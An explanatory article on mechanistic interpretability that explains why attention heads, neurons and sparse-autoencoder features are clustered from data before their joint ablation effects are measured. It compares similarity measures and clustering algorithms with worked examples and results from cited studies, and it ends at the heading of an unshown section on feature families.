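# Clustering neural network components from data before measuring their interactions

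## Why group a network's components before measuring their interactions?

Large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that pass along a vector of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Inside a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, while neurons, which are in a block called the MLP, work on one position at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a model's behavior by what these parts do. They usually begin by finding which parts matter for a task. Finding which parts matter jointly is harder, partly because there are far too many combinations to test. One remedy is to group the parts first and then test the groups.

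### Components and how to switch them off

A component is any part of a network that a researcher can switch off or replace on its own, such as a head, a neuron or a unit of a *sparse autoencoder*. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to separate these concepts. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of coefficients c, then rebuilds x from that list. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) the encoder is c = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂), where W is a learned matrix, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A penalty during training pushes most coefficients to zero, so only a few are active on any one token. Each unit, called a *feature*, pairs one coefficient with one direction in the model's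 activation space. One feature might be active on the names of cities and on little else. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists 16,384 features for a single layer of one of Google's smaller models, and the autoencoders in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) have from 32K to 128K features per layer.

Ablation means switching a component off, or replacing its activation with a reference value, to see how the output changes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a small language model, completes sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The right next word is "Mary". Setting an attention head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the head's average output. So they replaced the output with its mean over similar sentences containing three unrelated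 names. This removes the information about which name the head was passing on, but keeps the information that it was passing on a name. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats every ablation as a dose, since setting an output to zero, averaging it, and swapping in a value from another prompt each remove a different amount of signal, and that amount is determined by the data rather than the experimenter.

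The *value function* v(S) is the model's score on a task when only the components in the set S stay intact and the rest are ablated. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used the attention heads from three neighboring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the components. They zeroed those outside S and measured v(S) as the model's accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. Heads in the other layers stayed on throughout.

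### What an interaction is

Suppose a task requires copying a name to the end of a sentence, and heads a and b can each do it alone. The model still succeeds if either head is removed, but fails if both are. Someone who removes heads one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

The pairwise *interaction* reveals the mistake. It is v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set, which equals the amount b adds to the score when a is present minus the amount it adds when a is absent. Here b adds 0 when a is present and 1 when a is absent, so the interaction is −1. If the two heads instead form a chain in which b is useless without a, the interaction is +1. If each simply contributes half of the score, the interaction is zero.

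An attribution, a number that credits part of the output to one component, cannot distinguish redundant components from components in a chain. For example, the *Shapley value*, the best-known rule for sharing credit, is the average amount a component adds to the output when components are switched on one at a time, taken over all possible orders. If two heads are redundant, the first one switched on adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each averages one half. If two components form a chain, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each again averages one half.

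| Two heads that are | v(∅) | v(a) | v(b) | v(ab) | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| redundant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| independent | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| a chain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | +1 |

This happens because one number per component cannot show how the components combine, not because the arithmetic is wrong. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: components that never add anything get no credit, the credits sum to the total, interchangeable components get equal credit, and when two tasks are added together, so are their credits. The second and third conditions are enough to force the halves in the table.

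Real models contain redundant heads. In GPT-2 small, three "name mover" heads write the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three changes the model's margin in favor of the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57. (Wang and colleagues, who discovered the effect, measured a 5% drop in their own setup.) The change is small because eight backup heads take over. When the three name movers and the eight backups are ablated together, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

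Discarding every component whose removal does little, then testing combinations of the rest, would throw out the backups. This shortcut is attractive because so many heads seem expendable; the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a finding that 70–90% of the heads in the language model BERT can be removed with minimal loss. But Gong and colleagues prove that every measurement of a single component in the intact model can be identical for a perfectly dormant backup and a truly irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, ranking the 141 other heads by the effect of ablating each one alone barely picked out the eight backups, scoring 0.603 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

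Removing components in pairs is not always enough either. If three heads are redundant with one another, removing any two does not hurt performance, and the model fails at the task only when all three are removed.

### The count

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads, such as Llama-3.1-8B, has 1,024 heads. The table gives the number of pairs and triples of heads, and how long it would take to run one joint ablation on every pair and every triple. The times assume one second per ablation, which is only a rough reference because a real test runs the model on a whole batch of prompts.

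| Units | Pairs | Time | Triples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 heads | 523,776 | 6 days | 178,433,024 | 5.7 years |
| 16,384 features | 134,209,536 | 4.3 years | 732,873,539,584 | 23,000 years |
| 30 groups | 435 | 7 minutes | 4,060 | 68 minutes |

Given enough time, a laboratory could measure every pair of heads in a model of this size. Measuring every triple of heads would be impractical, and so would measuring every pair of features, even though the second row covers only one layer's dictionary. Larger models have many more pairs. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 13.1 million pairs of heads.

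Exact Shapley values take even more computation, because they require v for every subset of the components. For 1,024 heads, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ subsets, a number with 309 digits. For 30 groups, it is about 1.07 billion, which is still too many runs of a large model, so researchers normally estimate the values by sampling random orders of the groups. Grouping greatly reduces the computation needed to measure pairs and triples, but some methods skip it and search directly for the few strong interactions.

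### Treating a group as one component

A *partition* divides all the components into groups that do not overlap. Given a partition into groups G₁ to Gₘ, the *quotient game* is the value function that treats each group as a single component and assigns to any selection of groups the value v of all their members together. The word "game" comes from the economics of cooperation, where the Shapley value originated and the components are players. The interaction between two groups is measured with the same four tests as for two heads, but with whole groups switched on and off. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) note in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that the computation needed for exact credit then falls from the order of 2ⁿ, for n components, to the order of 2ᵐ, for m groups. If individual members also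 need credit, an extension of the Shapley value called the Owen value divides each group's credit among its members.

The drawback of grouping is that it hides interactions inside each group, and the interactions that remain depend on how the components are grouped. Suppose a network has three heads, a, b and c, and succeeds at a task only when c and at least one of a and b are on. If a and b form one group and c another, neither group succeeds alone but both together do, so the interaction between them is +1. The results don't show that a and b are redundant. If a and c form one group and b another, the first group succeeds alone and b adds nothing, so the interaction is zero. The network and v are the same in both cases, so two researchers who use different partitions could correctly calculate opposite findings about whether the network contains an interaction.

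### Groups from the architecture and groups from data

The simplest way to partition a network's attention heads is to group them by layer. This requires no data or clustering algorithm, and the groups are the same for every task. But a layer only marks a position in the order of computation, and heads in the same layer may have different functions. Wang and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, head 0 of layer 10 is a name mover, which raises the score of the correct name, while head 7 of the same layer writes in the opposite direction and lowers that score. If we ablate all of layer 10 together, the two effects partly cancel. The other two name movers are in layer 9, so grouping by layer separates them from head 0 and puts head 0 in the same group as a head with the opposite effect.

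Components that perform one function can also be spread across most of a network's layers. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) sorted the 144 heads of GPT-2 small into five communities by how well their weights line up. Each community spans at least eight of the twelve layers. Freezing one community of 30 heads at their average outputs removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier in its context, while freezing only the five heads already known for this kind of copying removed 60.8%. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9%, so the depth of the heads cannot explain the result. This is good evidence against grouping heads by layer, but only indirect evidence for grouping them from data, because these communities came from the weights alone.

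Data-driven grouping means running the model on many inputs, recording what each component does, and grouping the components that behave alike. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, did a version of this by eye for Chinchilla. They looked at where the important heads attend when the model answers multiple-choice questions and found roughly four groups, one of which attends to the letter of the correct answer. They warn that the boundaries between groups are not sharp. They also warn against treating a whole MLP layer as one unit, an architectural grouping they had used themselves, because it hides which neurons are active and what each one does.

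Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, automated the idea by clustering heads that focus their attention on the same inputs, then ablated the clusters to test whether they did anything. The clearest cluster, in the model OLMo 1B, was five heads that are all in the first layer, so data-driven groups do not have to cross layers. The whole layer would still have been a poor group, because its other eleven heads seem to have contributed little. Removing the five heads raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by 1.85, and removing all sixteen heads in the layer raised it by 1.78. These exact figures deserve little weight, because the model got only 1% of the test items right before any heads were removed. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, Xu found a cluster that was statistically real but whose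 removal lowered the loss. Similar behavior on data is therefore a reason to propose a group, but ablation is still needed to show what the group does.

Grouping components by layer also hides the interactions between heads in the same layer. Butler and colleagues found that these interactions grow markedly stronger toward the end of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### A theory borrowed from input features

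Much of the theory was developed for the input features of predictive models, such as the columns of a loan application. Miroshnikov and colleagues group columns that carry overlapping information, because otherwise the credit for one underlying fact is split among many columns and each looks unimportant. Their value function estimates what the model would predict if some columns were unknown, and there are two standard ways to compute it. One averages over the values that the missing columns tend to take given the known ones, and the other ignores that dependence. If the groups are statistically independent of each other, both methods give the same quotient game, which is a strong argument for grouping columns by dependence.

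The definitions of the Shapley value and the quotient game carry over to heads and features, because they require only a number v(S) for every set S, which ablation provides. Butler and colleagues ran the same algorithm on masked words and on zeroed heads. The guarantee about independent groups will rarely apply to heads, because all the heads in a network compute from the same input and later heads take earlier heads' outputs as input. Masking one word also leaves the other words unchanged, whereas ablating a head changes what later components receive. Ahmad and colleagues disturbed one or two key neurons in each of four language models and measured 81 downstream units, 68 of which changed their contribution to the answer roughly in proportion to the signal removed. Removing a column from a loan application doesn't change the other columns, so a grouping rule that works for columns needs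 new evidence before anyone relies on it inside a network.

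## What makes two components similar, and how does similarity become a set of groups?

To group components from data, a researcher first scores how similar each pair is, then runs a clustering algorithm on the scores. There are about a dozen reasonable ways to define similarity, and they can group the same components quite differently, so choosing a definition deserves at least as much care as the clustering.

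### Components that respond to the same inputs

The simplest measures compare two components' activations. Let hᵢ(x) be the activation of component i on input x, and h̄ᵢ its average over K inputs. The covariance of components i and j is

cov(i, j) = Σₓ (hᵢ(x) − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ(x) − h̄ⱼ) / (K − 1)

which is large when both components rise above their averages on the same inputs. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the size of the activations. A few highly variable components can dominate a grouping that uses covariance. Correlation prevents this, but it gives a component that barely moves as much weight as one that moves a lot.

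Sparse-autoencoder features are zero on most inputs, so researchers often record only whether a feature fired, not how strongly. Suppose that on 10,000 texts feature A fires on 1,000, feature B fires on 100, and both fire on 95. A might fire on texts about sport and B on texts about tennis. If the two were independent, both would fire on about 10 texts, so they are clearly related, but this doesn't establish how similar they are. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried five similarity scores for counts like these, and the table adds normalized mutual information. N is the number of texts, n(A) and n(B) are the numbers on which each feature fires, and n(AB) is the number on which both fire.

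| Score | Formula | Value for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | n(AB) / the smaller of n(A) and n(B) | 0.95 |
| Simple matching | (texts with both + texts with neither) / N | 0.91 |
| Phi | (N·n(AB) − n(A)·n(B)) / √(n(A)·(N − n(A))·n(B)·(N − n(B))) | 0.28 |
| Dice | 2·n(AB) / (n(A) + n(B)) | 0.17 |
| Normalized mutual information | 2·I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B)) | 0.11 |
| Jaccard | n(AB) / (n(A) + n(B) − n(AB)) | 0.09 |

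Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. In the mutual information formula, H is the uncertainty about whether a feature fires, and I is how much that uncertainty falls once we know whether the other feature fired. The version in the table divides I by the average of the two features' uncertainties. Dividing by the smaller one instead would give 0.36.

The scores differ so much mainly because of the 905 texts on which A fires alone. Overlap ignores them, which helps find specific features inside general ones, as in the feature families of the next section. But a feature that fires on 95% of all texts would have an overlap of about 0.95 with almost any other feature, even an unrelated one, whereas phi for an unrelated pair would be about zero. Jaccard and Dice are lowered by the 905 texts, so they are high only for near-duplicates. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful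 Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), which is about vision models, treats a Jaccard score above 0.5 as a sign of possible redundancy, and about 1,700 features of one autoencoder exceed that threshold. Simple matching is a poor choice for sparse features because it counts shared inactivity as similarity, so two features that each fire on ten texts, but never on the same one, would score 0.998.

"Firing together" also needs a definition. Li and colleagues counted two features as co-active if both fired somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens, which picks up shared subject matter. A narrower definition would require both to fire on the same token, but then a feature for opening brackets and one for closing brackets could look unrelated.

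### Components that affect the output in the same way

All of these scores describe when a component is active. They leave out what it does to the rest of the network. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, call similarity in what drives two components *upstream* and similarity in what the two components do to the output *downstream*. Covariance is an upstream measure. They add three measures that use derivatives, each averaged over the dataset:

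- Input sensitivity is the dot product of ∂hᵢ/∂x and ∂hⱼ/∂x. It is high if the same small changes to the input move both components. This is also an upstream measure.
- Output sensitivity is the dot product of ∂y/∂hᵢ and ∂y/∂hⱼ, where y is the vector of the network's outputs. It is high if small changes to either component move the same outputs. This is a downstream measure.
- The loss Hessian is ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ, where L is the loss on the task. It is high if the effect of changing one component depends on the value of the other. This is a downstream measure too.

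The Hessian is closely related to the interactions we want to measure. If we nudge component i by a small amount δᵢ and component j by δⱼ, the loss changes by the sum of the two separate changes plus about δᵢδⱼ times the Hessian entry for i and j. So this entry measures the pairwise interaction for very small nudges. Grouping components by the Hessian should therefore put strong interactions inside the groups and leave weak ones between them, which grouping by correlation need not do.

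Derivatives describe the effects of small changes, but ablation is a large change. The backup heads in GPT-2 small take over only after the main heads are removed, so a derivative taken in the intact model could easily miss them. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same point about editing features, where the effect of a finite edit depends on how the gradient changes during the edit.

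Lange and colleagues take the absolute value of all four similarity measures, so two components with exactly opposite effects on the output count as highly similar. That may be fine for finding components that are involved in the same question, but it is bad for choosing components to ablate as a group, because their effects would partly cancel, as with the two opposed heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small.

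### Features that write in the same direction

Sparse-autoencoder features can be compared without any data by using their decoder vectors. A feature's decoder vector d is the direction it adds to the model's activations, and the cosine similarity of two features is dᵢ·dⱼ / (|dᵢ||dⱼ|). It equals 1 if they write in the same direction and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. Each feature also has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for using the decoder to look for redundant features, because the encoder works as a gate and its direction carries little information about the feature's content.

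But a feature with the right decoder direction can still fire on the wrong inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that the autoencoder may learn a decoder vector in the right direction while another feature nearly always activates instead. Across the features in that audit, decoder cosine had a correlation of 0.657 with how specific the effect of ablation was, so decoder cosine is informative but far from sufficient.

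Decoder cosine similarity is also a poor guide to which features interact. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for triples in which a feature already present in the model and a feature written by the next MLP block jointly predict a third. Their score takes the third feature's average activation when both are present, subtracts its averages when each is present, and adds its overall average. This has the same form as the pairwise interaction but uses observational data. They then ablated the MLP feature to see which triples were causal. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 38,125 triples had strong effects, and in 88.0% of those neither source feature had a cosine of 0.7 or more with the target. The figure was 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B, where they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates. Strong effects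 were still more common at high cosines, occurring in 70.2% of triples where the MLP feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% of all triples. A low cosine is therefore not a good reason to skip testing a pair of groups.

### Do upstream and downstream similarity give the same groups?

Lange and colleagues tested this directly by training 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained nine networks at each of 30 settings, varying two penalties on large weights (L1 and L2) and the amount of dropout, which switches off random units during training. They discarded the 21 networks that scored below 80%, leaving 249, and ran the same analysis on 500 untrained networks for comparison.

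In each hidden layer, they computed the similarity of every pair of units using the four measures above, each with and without dividing Sᵢⱼ by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which turns covariance into correlation. For each of these eight measures, they found the partition with the highest modularity, a score explained below. They then compared the eight partitions of the same layer, so any difference between them was due only to the similarity measure.

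The upstream measures gave similar groups to one another, and so did the downstream measures, but an upstream partition and a downstream partition of the same layer had little in common, although the researchers had expected broadly consistent results. Normalizing made little difference. Two units that respond to the same images therefore often have different downstream effects, so a researcher who clusters by correlation should not assume that the members of a group share an effect.

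The untrained networks make the result harder to interpret, because much of the agreement among downstream measures was already there before training, while the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Part of the downstream agreement may follow from how the measures are defined. In a network of ReLU units, the outputs are a piecewise linear function of the hidden activations, so the Hessian is JᵀMJ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs and M is the curvature of the loss. Output sensitivity is JᵀJ. The two measures are therefore closely related in any such network, trained or not, and their agreement is weak evidence that either reflects real structure. The gap between upstream and downstream groups also existed before training, which narrowed it slightly. With little regularization, however, the upstream measures gave groups that differed a good deal from one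 another, and with a strong L1 penalty the unnormalized downstream measures came moderately close to the upstream ones.

In the same experiment, Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would make networks less modular by spreading each function over many units, but it raised modularity more than either penalty did. The number of groups hardly changed, so the increase came from a sharper contrast between similarity within groups and similarity across them. They attribute this to redundancy, with units in a group becoming near copies of each other, perhaps so that a copy can pass on the information when one unit is off. If that is right, a high modularity score can reflect duplication more than any division of labor.

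Redundant groups also occur in language models. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". They ablated the other neurons in those six layers, except a few that matter on a large share of all prompts, and then removed subsets of the six. Removing any one barely changed the prediction, with a divergence of 0.06 to 0.07 from the original, while removing all six raised the divergence to 4.56. The strong interactions here are inside the group, so a test for interactions between groups would miss them.

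### Later evidence from transformers

Evidence from transformers suggests that the gap between upstream and downstream groups is not specific to the networks in the MNIST experiment, which were tiny and had one easy task. However, none of this evidence comes from repeating the eight-way comparison.

Upstream and downstream similarity can put the same component in different groups. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes neurons that detect one concept and write a related one, such as detecting "Ireland" and writing "Dublin". Upstream similarity would group such a neuron with other neurons for Ireland, and downstream similarity would group it with other neurons for Dublin. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models and gave each feature two scores.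 The input score measures how well the tokens that activate the feature match the tokens its decoder direction favors, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those favored tokens. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, and few features scored high on both.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe each neuron in a circuit of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by two lists, one for how much each input token contributes to it and one for how much it contributes to each candidate output. They often saw neurons with similar inputs and opposite outputs. When they joined the two lists end to end and ran a standard clustering algorithm with 16 groups, 14.4% of the pairs inside groups had opposite effects on every output. This fell to 0.1% when they changed the similarity measure and switched to a spectral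 algorithm. The new measure computes input similarity a and output similarity c separately, sets negative values to zero, and combines them as 2ac/(a + c), which is zero unless the two neurons are similar in both inputs and outputs.

Shilov and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. For each prompt, they picked the five highest-scoring neurons in every layer. They then linked neurons that often appeared in these lists together and clustered the links. They ran this on a million prompts, using different scores to choose the neurons. For each score, they counted the prompts on which some group passed ablation tests in at least one layer. A group passed if removing it markedly changed the prediction and keeping it while ablating nearly everything else in those layers preserved the prediction.

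| How neurons are scored | Prompts with a group that passes |
|---|---|
| Size of the activation | 2.72% |
| Size of the gradient | 6.31% |
| Activation times gradient | 9.94% |

The gradient here adds downstream information by measuring how sensitive the model's top prediction is to the neuron. Adding it more than tripled the yield. The comparison somewhat favors the gradient, because the tests measure effects on the output. It also varies how neurons enter the pool while keeping the grouping rule the same. Still, anyone who wants groups in order to measure interactions will be ablating them and watching the output, so these tests are relevant to that aim. Such a researcher should prefer a measure that includes downstream information, and use correlation or co-activation as a low-compute first pass.

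A weakness of downstream similarity is that it depends on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering a model along one direction can have different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of the intended effect. Averaging over a dataset may hide these differences, so the dataset should resemble the task on which the interactions will be measured.

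### Agglomerative clustering

Once every pair of components has a similarity, an algorithm uses these similarities to form groups. Agglomerative clustering first converts them to distances, for instance by subtracting them from 1. It then puts every component in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The record of merges is a tree, and cutting the tree at any height gives a partition.

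The algorithm needs a rule, called the linkage, for measuring the distance between two groups. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, and complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest. Suppose we want to split five components, at positions 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 on a line, into two groups.

Single linkage uses only the gaps between neighbors, which are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The algorithm joins 0 and 1, then adds 2.1, then 3.3, which gives a group of four and a group of one.

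Complete linkage also starts by joining 0 and 1. The distance from this pair to 2.1 now counts as 2.1, so the algorithm joins 2.1 and 3.3 instead, which are 1.2 apart. It then adds 4.6 to that second pair, at a distance of 2.5, rather than merging the two pairs, which are 3.3 apart. The result is a group of two and a group of three.

Single linkage tends to build long chains whose ends have little in common. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) in effect cuts a single-linkage tree at a cosine of 0.5. It links two Mistral-7B features whenever their decoder vectors have at least that cosine, and takes each connected set as a group. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so two links can connect features whose vectors are 120 degrees apart and point in partly opposite directions.

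Complete linkage prevents this, because no two members of a group can be farther apart than the height of the cut. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used it to decide which layers of a model could share one autoencoder. It suited this purpose because one very different layer could spoil the autoencoder for the rest of its group. However, complete linkage sometimes separates close neighbors, such as 1 and 2.1 in the example, which are only 1.1 apart.

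### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network and looks for pieces with weak links between them. Arora and colleagues use a standard form. Let A be the matrix of similarities, with no negative entries, and let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the row sums of A. The steps are:

1. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where I is the identity matrix.
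2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues, where k is the number of groups wanted.
3. Give each component k coordinates, one from each eigenvector.
4. Run k-means on these coordinates. This algorithm assigns each component to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats until nothing changes.

It is easiest to see why this works when the network consists of k pieces with no links between them. L then has exactly k eigenvalues equal to zero, and in the new coordinates the members of each piece lie along one line from the origin, at right angles to the lines of the other pieces. This is still approximately true when the links between pieces are weak.

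The normalization in the first step stops components with many strong links from dominating. In Arora and colleagues' comparison, leaving it out made the group sizes far more uneven. With 16 groups, the standard deviation of the sizes rose from 0.34 to 1.91 times the average size. One huge group and many tiny ones would be of little use for measuring interactions, because most interactions would be inside the huge group.

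### Modularity and Leiden

Modularity compares the similarity inside groups with what we would expect by chance. For each group g, let e be the share of all similarity that lies between its members, and let a be the share of all similarity that involves its members, with links to outsiders counted half. Then

Q = Σ (e − a²), summed over the groups.

The term a² is what e would be if links formed at random while each component kept its total similarity to the others. Suppose four heads form two pairs, with similarity 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between heads of different pairs. The total is 2 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.2, of which 1.8, or 82%, lies within pairs. Each pair accounts for half of the total, so the expected share within pairs is ¼ + ¼ = 50%, and Q is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Q falls to 1 − 1 = 0 if all four heads are in one group, and to −0.25 if each head is its own group.

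Modularity does not require choosing the number of groups in advance, because the best partition has whatever number gives the highest Q. Finding that partition exactly is infeasible for large networks. Lange and colleagues approximated it by using eigenvectors to split groups in two for as long as Q rose, then moving single units at random and favoring moves that raised Q. They also question the chance term, which comes from the study of random graphs, because random links may not be the right comparison for the similarity of units in a neural network.

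Leiden is a faster algorithm for maximizing modularity or other scores on large networks. It moves components one at a time into whichever group improves the score, ensures that each group is connected, then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

Shilov and colleagues used Leiden with a score that adds up the weights of all links inside groups and subtracts an adjustable resolution γ for every pair of components that share a group. In the highest-scoring partition, the average link inside each group is therefore at least γ, and raising γ produces smaller and tighter groups. The weight of a link is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which two neurons' joint appearances exceed the count expected from how often each neuron appears. In the sport and tennis example, the expected count is 10 and the standard deviation is about 3, so 95 joint firings give a z-score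 of about 28.

A z-score measures the strength of the evidence for a relationship rather than the strength of the relationship itself. With 100 times as many texts and the same proportions, phi would stay at 0.28 and the z-score would rise to about 285. Shilov and colleagues keep links with a z-score of at least 8. If they use the standard formula, that threshold corresponds to a phi of only about 0.0025 on ten million prompts, and most of the selection happens through γ. Because z-scores grow with the number of texts, a value of γ chosen for one dataset will not suit a dataset of another size.

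### Choosing the number of groups

Every method above except modularity requires choosing the number of groups or an equivalent setting, such as γ or the height of a cut. Arora and colleagues chose the number by hand. Ghilardi and colleagues took the largest distance within each group, averaged it over the groups, and used the smallest number of groups that kept this average below 0.2. They chose this limit by checking how well the resulting autoencoders reconstructed the activations. That seems the best kind of rule because it ties the number of groups to their purpose. When the purpose is measuring interactions, the choice also depends on how many measurements are feasible, since doubling the number of groups roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

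The silhouette score is a common general-purpose aid. For each component, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group, and let b be its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. It is near 1 for a component well inside its group and negative for one that is closer to another group. A component alone in its group gets 0 by convention. For the five points on a line, the average silhouette is 0.45 for the complete-linkage partition and 0.22 for the single-linkage partition. Even in the better partition, the point at 2.1 has a silhouette of −0.14, because on average it is closer to 0 and 1 than to the other members of its own group.

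Choosing the partition with the highest silhouette can still be a mistake. These are some of Arora and colleagues' results for 64 groups. Ward's method, a form of agglomerative clustering, merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups.

| Method | Silhouette | Unevenness of group sizes | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, normalized, 2ac/(a + c) | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.0% |
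| Spectral, unnormalized, average of a and c | 0.27 | 2.04 | 5.2% |
| k-means on joined lists | 0.02 | 4.16 | 10.3% |
| Ward on joined lists | −0.05 | 5.18 | 12.4% |

The second row has the highest silhouette, but its groups are much more uneven and more of them mix opposite effects. None of the silhouettes is high, so these neurons do not form cleanly separated clusters under any of the methods. Since the silhouette uses the same distances as the clustering, or similar ones, it does not test whether those distances were the right ones.

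There may be no single right number of groups. Shilov and colleagues tried 14 values of γ in their main run, and the best one gave groups that passed the ablation tests on 5.7% of held-out prompts. Pooling the groups from six values raised this to 10.3%. The best pair of values did not include the best single value. Apparently some mechanisms appear only at a coarse resolution and others only at a fine one. However, pooled groups overlap, so they don't form the partition that the quotient game requires. Someone who needs a partition has to accept the lower pass rate of a single value or run the analysis separately at each resolution. Whatever the value of γ, a partition assigns each neuron to just one group, although the neuron may take part in several mechanisms.

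### Stability

Small errors in the similarities can have large effects on the groups. In the linkage example, moving the point at 3.3 to 3.4 makes both single and complete linkage put 0, 1 and 2.1 in one group and the other two points in another, a partition that neither method gave before. It is therefore worth repeating the clustering on a second sample of data.

Similarities are least reliable for rare features. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, warn that correlations between features with fewer than about ten joint activations may be spurious. They also found that increasing the data from 10 million to 100 million tokens hardly changed their similarity tables. But the five points show that nearly identical similarities can produce different groups, and Shilov and colleagues report that their groups are sensitive both to the data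 and to γ.

Random seeds can affect the groups at several points. k-means and Leiden start from random choices, whose effect is easy to check by rerunning them. Autoencoders are a bigger problem because two of them trained on the same data can learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose found in a paper that Droste and colleagues cite. The components may then not match one to one, let alone the groups. Summary scores can still be steady. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, one hierarchy quality score varied by about 0.003 over three seeds and by about 0.03 between two similarity measures. This also suggests that the choice of measure matters more than chance, though features could still move between groups while the average score stays steady.

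Researchers compare two partitions of the same components using a score such as adjusted mutual information. The score is 1 for identical partitions and about 0 for partitions that agree only as much as random ones would.

### What a null model is for

Clustering algorithms return groups even when the data contain none. Researchers can check for this with a null model, a version of the data with the structure of interest removed, which shows what the same procedure produces by chance. Lange and colleagues, for example, compared trained networks with untrained ones. Their method usually found between two and six groups per layer in trained networks and similar numbers in untrained ones, so they conclude that the number of groups probably reflects the MNIST images more than the training.

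Li and colleagues tested whether features that fire together also point in similar directions. They clustered about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b by co-activation and again by decoder cosine, then compared the two partitions. Co-activation groups based on phi matched the geometry best, at 954 standard deviations above the match with shuffled labels. They also predicted each feature's co-activation group from its decoder vector, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random vectors. Each test rules out only the kind of chance it simulates, but together they show that the relationship is real. With this many features, however, even a modest match would be many standard deviations from chance, so the figure of 954 does not mean that the two partitions are nearly the same.

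For groups that will be ablated, the more useful null model also goes through the ablation tests. Shilov and colleagues took the groups that had passed on at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer. This kept the size of each group, the layers it spans and how often each neuron appears, and removed only the information about which neurons belong together. The shuffled groups passed on 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones, so most of the success depends on the grouping itself. Groups built from activation size alone passed on 2.72%, no better than the shuffled groups, though the shuffled groups had an advantage because the gradient-based score had already selected their neurons. Even so, without this comparison, a researcher who had clustered by activation would not have known that random groups of well-chosen neurons do just as well as the thousands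 of groups the clustering produced.

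## How are sparse-autoencoder features grouped into families?

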